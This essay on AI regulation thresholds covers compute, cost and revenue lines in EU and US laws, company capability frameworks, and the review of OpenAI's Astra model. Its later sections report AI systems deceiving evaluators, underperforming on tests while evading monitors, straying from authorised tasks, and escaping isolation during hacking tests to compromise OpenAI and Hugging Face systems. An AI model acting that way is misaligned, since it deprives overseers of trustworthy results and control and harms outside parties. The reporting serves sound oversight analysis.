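The payoffs explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a group can agree on 15 chips each. If one student holds back, everyone loses €15, so each student does better by keeping the agreement as long as the others do. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who contributes it. With the 5-cent payment, the contributor gets back 20 cents on a chip that cost €1. The group gets back €2, so it does best if everyone contributes every chip, which would leave each student with €30. If they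 all contribute only their ten cheap chips, the total is exactly 100, disaster is practically certain, and each goes home with €20.

Better science about where the danger point lies can help, but only if it narrows the range a great deal. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its cost to the giver only if the uncertain range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost always failed when it was large.

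These results are discouraging for a purely voluntary limit on AI. Estimates of the danger differ by many orders of magnitude. Companies could agree on a round number as a focal point, but each would know that disaster doesn't begin exactly there and that going slightly over would probably do no harm. The students' proposed targets had the same weakness.

An enforced limit is different, because the penalty begins at a point set by law. In the version with an uncertain threshold, a student loses 80 cents by contributing an expensive chip, so a fine of slightly more than 80 cents for each missing chip would make it worth contributing. The fine would work equally well for any target in a sensible range, so the organisers would not need to know the true danger point, but they would need to set the target high enough to make disaster unlikely.

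The experiments leave out some features of AI that could make agreement easier or harder. It could be easier because the handful of AI companies are subject to governments, and two or three governments could regulate most of them. The ten students had equal stakes and no government over them. Agreement could be harder because a generous student could make up for a selfish one by contributing more chips, but if a single company trains a model that escapes human control, its competitors' restraint will not make up for it.

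## Legal lines for AI based on computing power, cost and revenue

An enforceable legal limit on AI companies must use quantities that the companies can measure and a court can check. Nobody can directly measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, so since 2023 lawmakers have relied mostly on figures that companies already track: the amount of computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, and the company's revenue.

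### How a legal threshold works

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value, such as 10^26 operations. Anyone above that value faces more scrutiny than anyone below it. Such rules are common outside AI. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve.

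A threshold for AI can use a property of the developer, such as its number of employees, or the resources used to build a model, such as training compute. It can also use a property of the model, such as how well it finds security flaws in software, or a measure of its impact, such as its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the quantity that best matches the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could use revenue, while one that wants to prevent cyberattacks could use tests of hacking ability.

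They accept that most risks vary continuously and that a threshold has to rely on whatever people can measure. They therefore want AI laws to allow changes to the quantity a threshold is based on, as well as to the threshold's value.

### The main lines in late 2026

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training runs, security and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
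| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" that the developer can contest | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | In force, with penalties available since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Vetoed in September 2024 |
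| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | The same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

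None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model. The American ones rely mainly on disclosure, which gives outsiders the least power over a decision. Under the EU's law, which goes further, the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

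The EU's line is also more flexible than the others, because officials can correct its mistakes in both directions without changing the law. A developer that reaches 10^25 operations, or can foresee doing so, has two weeks to notify the Commission, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the line, after considering factors such as its test results or whether it has at least 10,000 business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

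California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which brings some decisions about unreleased models under scrutiny. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By comparison, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

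New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the act first applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

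The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override both state laws.

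### Why the laws count computation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but developers often learn that only after training a model, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen the model or caused serious harm with it. Compute gives an earlier warning because developers must plan it in advance, and it has been a rough guide to ability. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-2, a far weaker model.

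Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Before buying any computing time, a developer that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens can therefore estimate the total as 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is just above the EU's line and about an eighth of California's.

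Compute also does fairly well on the practical criteria that Bommasani and colleagues suggest. It is available early, there are reasonably well-accepted ways to measure it, and the operator of a data centre may be able to check a developer's figure. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon is closer to the real concern, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and experts may disagree about whether to trust the result. The number of users is known only after release.

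A line based on compute also spares small companies, since few can afford such large training runs. The cost test in SB 1047 was meant to guarantee this. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the cost was based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the model meets both the compute and cost tests. If the rent falls to $1, the same model costs $69 million and is no longer covered, although it is no less dangerous. The lowest amount of compute the bill covers rises to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

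The version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* in ETO AGORA would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but it kept the $100 million cost test. Officials who found a $40 million model dangerous could not have brought it under the law by lowering the compute threshold.

### What a fixed line catches after three years

A fixed line covers different models as technology improves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour compute limits in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but they expect better training methods to make any fixed limit outdated soon.

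Suppose developers need half as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose also that the largest training run uses 2 × 10^26 operations today and quadruples in size every year.

| | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
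| Operations in the largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.28 × 10^28 |

After three years, a developer can match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with an eighth of the computation, so a law with a fixed line at 10^26 no longer covers models of that ability. The weakest models it covers match a model that would take 8 × 10^26 operations to train today. Yet they are far from the frontier by then, since they use less than 1% of the computation in the largest training run.

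Whether the line has become too high or too low depends on its purpose. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, legislators need to lower the line to 1.25 × 10^25. To cover only the most advanced models, they need to raise it. Keeping the line at half the largest run, where it is today, would mean raising it to 6.4 × 10^27, 512 times the line for the dangerous ability.

California's legislators have given reasons both to raise the line and to lower it. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend definitions each year that cover models "at the frontier", which favours raising the line. But the legislators also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which favours lowering it, and they expected to need additional legislation for those models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier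 AI Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. Officials have to consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check.

Efficiency may improve faster than in the example. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in three years with about 4% of the computation.

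The Chinese company DeepSeek has already shown that a model below the EU's threshold can be highly capable. It trained its V3 model, which uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3 with comparatively little extra training, and Bommasani and colleagues counted R1 among the frontier models of March 2025.

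### Computation that the lines miss

Many newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. This computation happens after training, when someone asks a question. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's line, and let its model spend ten times as long on each hard problem. The model might then outperform one trained above the line, with no increase in its own training compute.

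*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the early focus on "pre-training", in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has become more important, and so has the computation people spend when they use a model. SB 53 partly deals with this problem by counting reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it doesn't count computation during use.

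Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one's answers. Suppose a company has a large model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text. If the large model has 100 billion parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text takes 2 × 10^23 operations. If training the small model on this text takes another 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^24. The EU's rules count the computation used to generate training text, but the small model's total is still far below 10^25, even though the model may have learned some of the large model's most dangerous abilities.

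SB 1047 would have covered a modified version of a covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule would still have missed a cheap modification that removed a model's safeguards.

Because of these weaknesses, Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using compute alone. They think that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. This suggests setting the line fairly low and keeping the initial duties light. A developer flagged unnecessarily can show that its model is harmless, but a dangerous model that falls below the line might never be examined. The EU's presumption works somewhat like this, though a developer that can't rebut it faces substantial duties.

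### How many models cross the lines

The available counts of models above the EU's line of 10^25 operations differ. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reported in April 2026 that a database kept by the research group Epoch AI listed 12 notable models above the line. In May, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put the number above 30. So many models are unlikely to have crossed the line in a month, and Epoch had already counted more than 30 in June 2025. The lower figure therefore probably reflects a narrower definition, and the higher one is probably an undercount by now.

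Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU's line in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the line, but it had not committed to doing so.

There is no reliable public count of models above the 10^26 line. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* noted that few companies had publicly disclosed crossing it. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute from its size, its training data or the developer's chips, but companies often keep these secret, so the public can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers.

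In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% ranges). They also considered a line that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this moving line was only 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models thoroughly each year could keep up with the moving line but would eventually fall behind with a fixed one.

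### Newsom's objections to SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

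Newsom argued that ranking models by size puts them in the wrong order of danger. A small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses might help someone make a weapon, while a much larger model that produces videos might not. This is a fair complaint about a specific fault, and it does not commit the continuum fallacy. He would have committed the fallacy if he had argued that no line can be justified between a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 10^26 because the two hardly differ.

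But Newsom's point about small models is a better reason to amend the bill than to veto it. The 2023 executive order had already partly dealt with this problem by setting a line for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. A law that covers only some dangerous models is still useful unless it makes people careless about the rest, which Newsom feared but gave no evidence for.

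His complaint about settings is also weaker for the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. The setting matters a great deal when a hospital uses a model to choose treatments. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can ask the same model that other people use to write shopping lists, so for that danger, what the model can do matters more than what most customers do with it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 line and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. It does even less to address his concern about small models, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. If he had objected only because training compute is a bad measure, he should have rejected this law too.

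The best defence of his two decisions is that much less depends on the line in SB 53 than on the one in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut down their models and pay for yearly audits. SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. A crude line does less damage when the duties above it are light, so someone can reasonably accept 10^26 operations as the trigger for a published report but not for an audit.

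### Lines based on the company

Lawmakers could regulate companies instead of models. This would avoid having to decide whether each new version counts as a separate model, and it would let regulators examine a company's security and its use of unreleased models.

Bommasani and colleagues caution against basing legal thresholds on ordinary measures of company size. Some leading AI companies have few employees relative to their importance, and small organisations can build influential models, as DeepSeek did. A threshold based on revenue or headcount alone would also cover a supermarket chain that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering such companies by combining compute with revenue, but this leaves a gap.

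A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, sell nothing, and train a model with 10^27 operations that it uses only to design a successor. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue. It wouldn't have to publish a safety plan or send the state its assessments of the risks from using the model internally. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model, because it hasn't released it. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $600 million in revenue and a much weaker model, trained with just over 10^26 operations, would have all these duties and face the penalties.

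This gap affects one of the riskiest decisions on the ladder, setting an unreleased frontier model to work on its successor. The revenue test is a sensible way to spare small businesses paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company with rich investors can afford. Spending would be a better measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies rather than models, and suggests a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. That would cover the start-up before it made a sale. Like any company-based line, it would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small developer.

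SB 53's revenue test adds together the revenues of all companies under common control, so a large company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

### A line that moves with the frontier

Brundage and colleagues, who propose independent audits of the leading AI developers, define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Their definition does not use compute or revenue.

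Suppose the best model scores 100 today and the best a year ago scored 80. Then any model that scores at least 80 counts as frontier AI. In a year, the line moves up to 100 without anyone changing the law. A model that reaches 100 then counts whether it got there through a huge training run, better algorithms or more computation at the time of use.

One problem is that the number of models above the line depends on the pace of progress. If last year's best model had scored 98 instead of 80, only models scoring between 98 and 100 would count, although those just below 98 might be almost as dangerous. Rapid progress brings in many more models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that their definition leaves out specialised models that do badly on general tests but have dangerous abilities in one area, which was one of Newsom's concerns. They suggest that lawmakers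 could add separate lines for particular dangers.

A moving line also measures a model's position relative to its rivals rather than its danger. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can still do so two years later, when better models have pushed it out of the frontier category. By then, auditors may know the model well, and it may add little to the risk from newer models. But a regulator that looks only at the newest models can lose track of the total risk, as can one that looks only at marginal risk.

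The definition is also hard to apply before training, because a developer can't be sure how its model will score or how well competitors' models will have done by the time training ends. It is therefore better suited to deciding which companies to audit than which training runs to regulate in advance. Brundage and colleagues admit that imperfect proxies such as compute and revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

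### What companies do when a line moves

If California raises its line to keep up with the most advanced models, developers of some models will no longer have to follow the law. A change in American merger law suggests how they might respond. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait while officials decide whether it would harm competition. In 2001, Congress raised the main threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million. Mergers below the new threshold could still be illegal, but companies no longer had to report them in advance.

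*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studied the effects of exempting more mergers from notification. Notifications fell by about 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply among deals of that size. There was no similar rise among larger deals that still required notification, so general economic conditions are unlikely to explain the increase. Companies seem to have gone ahead with mergers they would have avoided if officials had been watching.

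The comparison with AI is imperfect. Merging with a competitor can be profitable because it harms customers, while an AI developer has its own reasons to test a model, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. Still, Wollmann's results are a reason not to assume that companies just above a line will behave the same way once they are exempt. A developer that no longer has to publish its safety tests might run fewer of them.

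Nobody appears to have documented this kind of response to the AI laws' compute lines. The laws are new, few companies are near the lines, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether a developer stopped just short. Companies may also have little reason to avoid SB 53, since a developer that spends over $100 million on a training run is unlikely to weaken its model just to avoid writing a report. Developers have more reason to avoid the EU's duties, which are heavier.

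Another AI rule, New York City's law on hiring software, provides better evidence. It requires employers to publish independent bias audits of the software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might have decided that the rule didn't apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite this study as a reason to prefer thresholds that outsiders can verify.

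Chip makers have designed chips to fit just under a legal line. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, fast enough to be restricted. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Sales of the A800 were legal until the government changed the test a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had adapted for China in the same way.

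## Who judges whether an AI project has crossed a line

An official with the right equipment could confirm how fast an Nvidia chip exchanges data. Dangerous abilities in an AI model are much harder to check, because someone usually has to test the model at length to find them. If outsiders are allowed to examine only the projects above a line, they often can't tell which projects those are without examining them first. At present, the companies mostly make that judgment themselves by testing their own models and announcing the result.

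### A cheap notice and a full review

Regulators usually screen in two stages. Many companies file a short notice, and officials use the notices to pick a few projects for a full review. Under American merger law, for example, officials demand extensive documents for only a few per cent of the mergers that companies report.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 AI projects begin in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A full review costs $5 million and always finds the danger, while a notice costs $10,000. Reviewing every project would cost $5 billion. If officials read all the notices first and review only the projects they flag, and they flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones, they review 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones. This costs $345 million, including the notices, and misses two dangerous projects.

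Officials could also flag projects more readily. If they caught 95% of the dangerous projects but flagged 20% of the harmless ones, they would have to review 215 projects. Finding one more dangerous project would cost another $740 million, which is worth paying if the project could kill thousands of people but not if it could cause only a $10 million fraud.

Somebody still has to decide who files a notice, so the first stage needs its own line. A low threshold for training compute could serve as that line, since filing takes little effort.

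The weak point is that the company writes the notice, and it may lie or not know what its model can do. Random checks find few such cases. If officials in the example also reviewed 50 of the 933 unflagged projects at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two they missed. The checks are useful mainly because a company that lies can't be sure of getting away with it.

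### Capability thresholds at three companies

AI companies use a similar process internally. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger specified precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For example, a model that helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon is High, and a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one is Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before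 releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides.

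Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats the result of any single round of testing as the minimum the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

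According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy set out the protections required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold but had the required safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

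Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and added measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* states that the company had hoped thresholds fixed in advance would give the whole industry clear points at which to act, but found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The current policy includes a table of capability thresholds with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes Risk Reports on its own models. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers.

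In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy is built on flexibility and that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. His criticism is fair even if the old thresholds were badly placed, because outsiders can't rely much on a line that the company may redraw when a model gets close to it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the level itself, so the company knew that one of its next models might. The alert threshold has borderline cases too, but a mistake there leads only to some extra testing.

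### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyberattack capabilities. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements but kept testing the model.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and that its safeguards were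 good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI therefore worked out much of the standard while preparing the model for release. It paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI also judged when the new controls became good enough, and whether the pause amounted to the promised halt depends on that judgment.

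The company did give its own product its most alarming rating, and it published unflattering facts about the model. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. That was a large improvement on the 59% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

The Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, but objects that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and did the assessment itself. The institute wants a registry of systems that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evidence for each. Outsiders had trouble checking even basic facts about the process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness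 team*).

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute considered this support for the Critical rating. The report came three months after the release, too late to inform the decision.

Outside testers' work may also get harder. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, the model evaded the company's monitors. OpenAI stresses that it mostly found this behaviour by instructing the model to do it. Still, if a model can hide an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, whoever runs the test.

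### Whether to release a Critical model

William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, has described an argument inside the company over its first framework, in 2023. The early draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to release one. Saunders and several others pressed for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise.

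The release of Astra did not clearly break it, because the rating no longer means the same thing. OpenAI's 2023 framework scored models before and after safeguards, and the second score decided whether the company could release them. The 2025 framework rates what the model can do, and OpenAI then judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model rated Critical can therefore be acceptable to release if its safeguards work. This makes sense, since a dangerous ability does less harm if almost nobody can use it, but it makes the decision depend much more on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards.

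Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could override the advisory group, and nobody outside the company had a defined role in the decision. He eventually resigned. Departing staff at the time had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars, so the company could have fired an adviser who disagreed and kept them quiet. OpenAI withdrew these terms after they became public.

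He concluded that people who make dangerous decisions should seek as broad and legitimate an authority for them as circumstances allow. One reader replied that accountability to "the public" often backfires. The public misunderstands a statement, so the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only its press office speaks. This reader thought a small group of trusted people should examine the decisions closely, in a way the public can see. Another reader thought it more important to inform people about the models and the safety process than to obtain their authority. A third suggested asking how many careful people without a conflict of interest had considered the decision, and how far they agreed.

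Saunders conceded that his principle was poorly defined and perhaps too idealistic. But the replies also support outside scrutiny. OpenAI already has a small group that examines its decisions closely, and the group's weakness is that the people it advises choose its members.

### Three events that tested company judgement

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

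OpenAI's rejection of its own model is evidence that a company can turn down a product when a lot of money is at stake. It is weaker evidence of how reliably OpenAI does so, because outsiders heard about the model that failed but cannot check how narrowly others passed.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. OpenAI said the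 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell outsiders, especially about a model that is good at hacking. But an outside evaluator depends on insiders to say which tests would be informative and which results look odd. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities. METR is a private body, so talking to it does not count as such a report. Legislators who want private auditors to do this work could extend the protection to employees who talk to them.

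On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

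### Training, internal use or release

If Anthropic is right, a rule that applies only to releases would leave out some of the most dangerous models, and might even give companies a reason not to release them. An accident in 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

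Reviewers who come in earlier can prevent more, but they have less to examine.

| When the review takes place | What reviewers can examine | What may already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans, security and forecasts | Nothing involving this model |
| Before wide internal use | A working model | Theft, or an escape during training or testing |
| Before release | A working model and a record of how it behaved inside the company | Sabotage by the model, misuse by staff, or flaws built into its successor |

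The best time for a thorough review is before a company begins using a model widely in-house, with a notice and a security check before training. Reviewing every training run in depth would be wasteful, because most of what reviewers want to know does not exist at that stage. Waiting until release would be too late if the company uses the model to design the next one. A further review before release could focus on misuse by customers, since the earlier one would have covered much of the rest.

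OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company also added an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

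These changes make the checks happen earlier but leave the company in charge of them. OpenAI also wants public institutions to be able to test models before deployment. That would be a large step, though it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident if "deployment" meant only release to customers.

### Auditors and agencies as judges

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, including their unreleased models, their security and how they make decisions about safety. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the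 second-lowest for the leading developers.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a public body to audit the auditors. They also propose that audits lapse when the facts behind them change, which matters because a company may update an AI product every few weeks.

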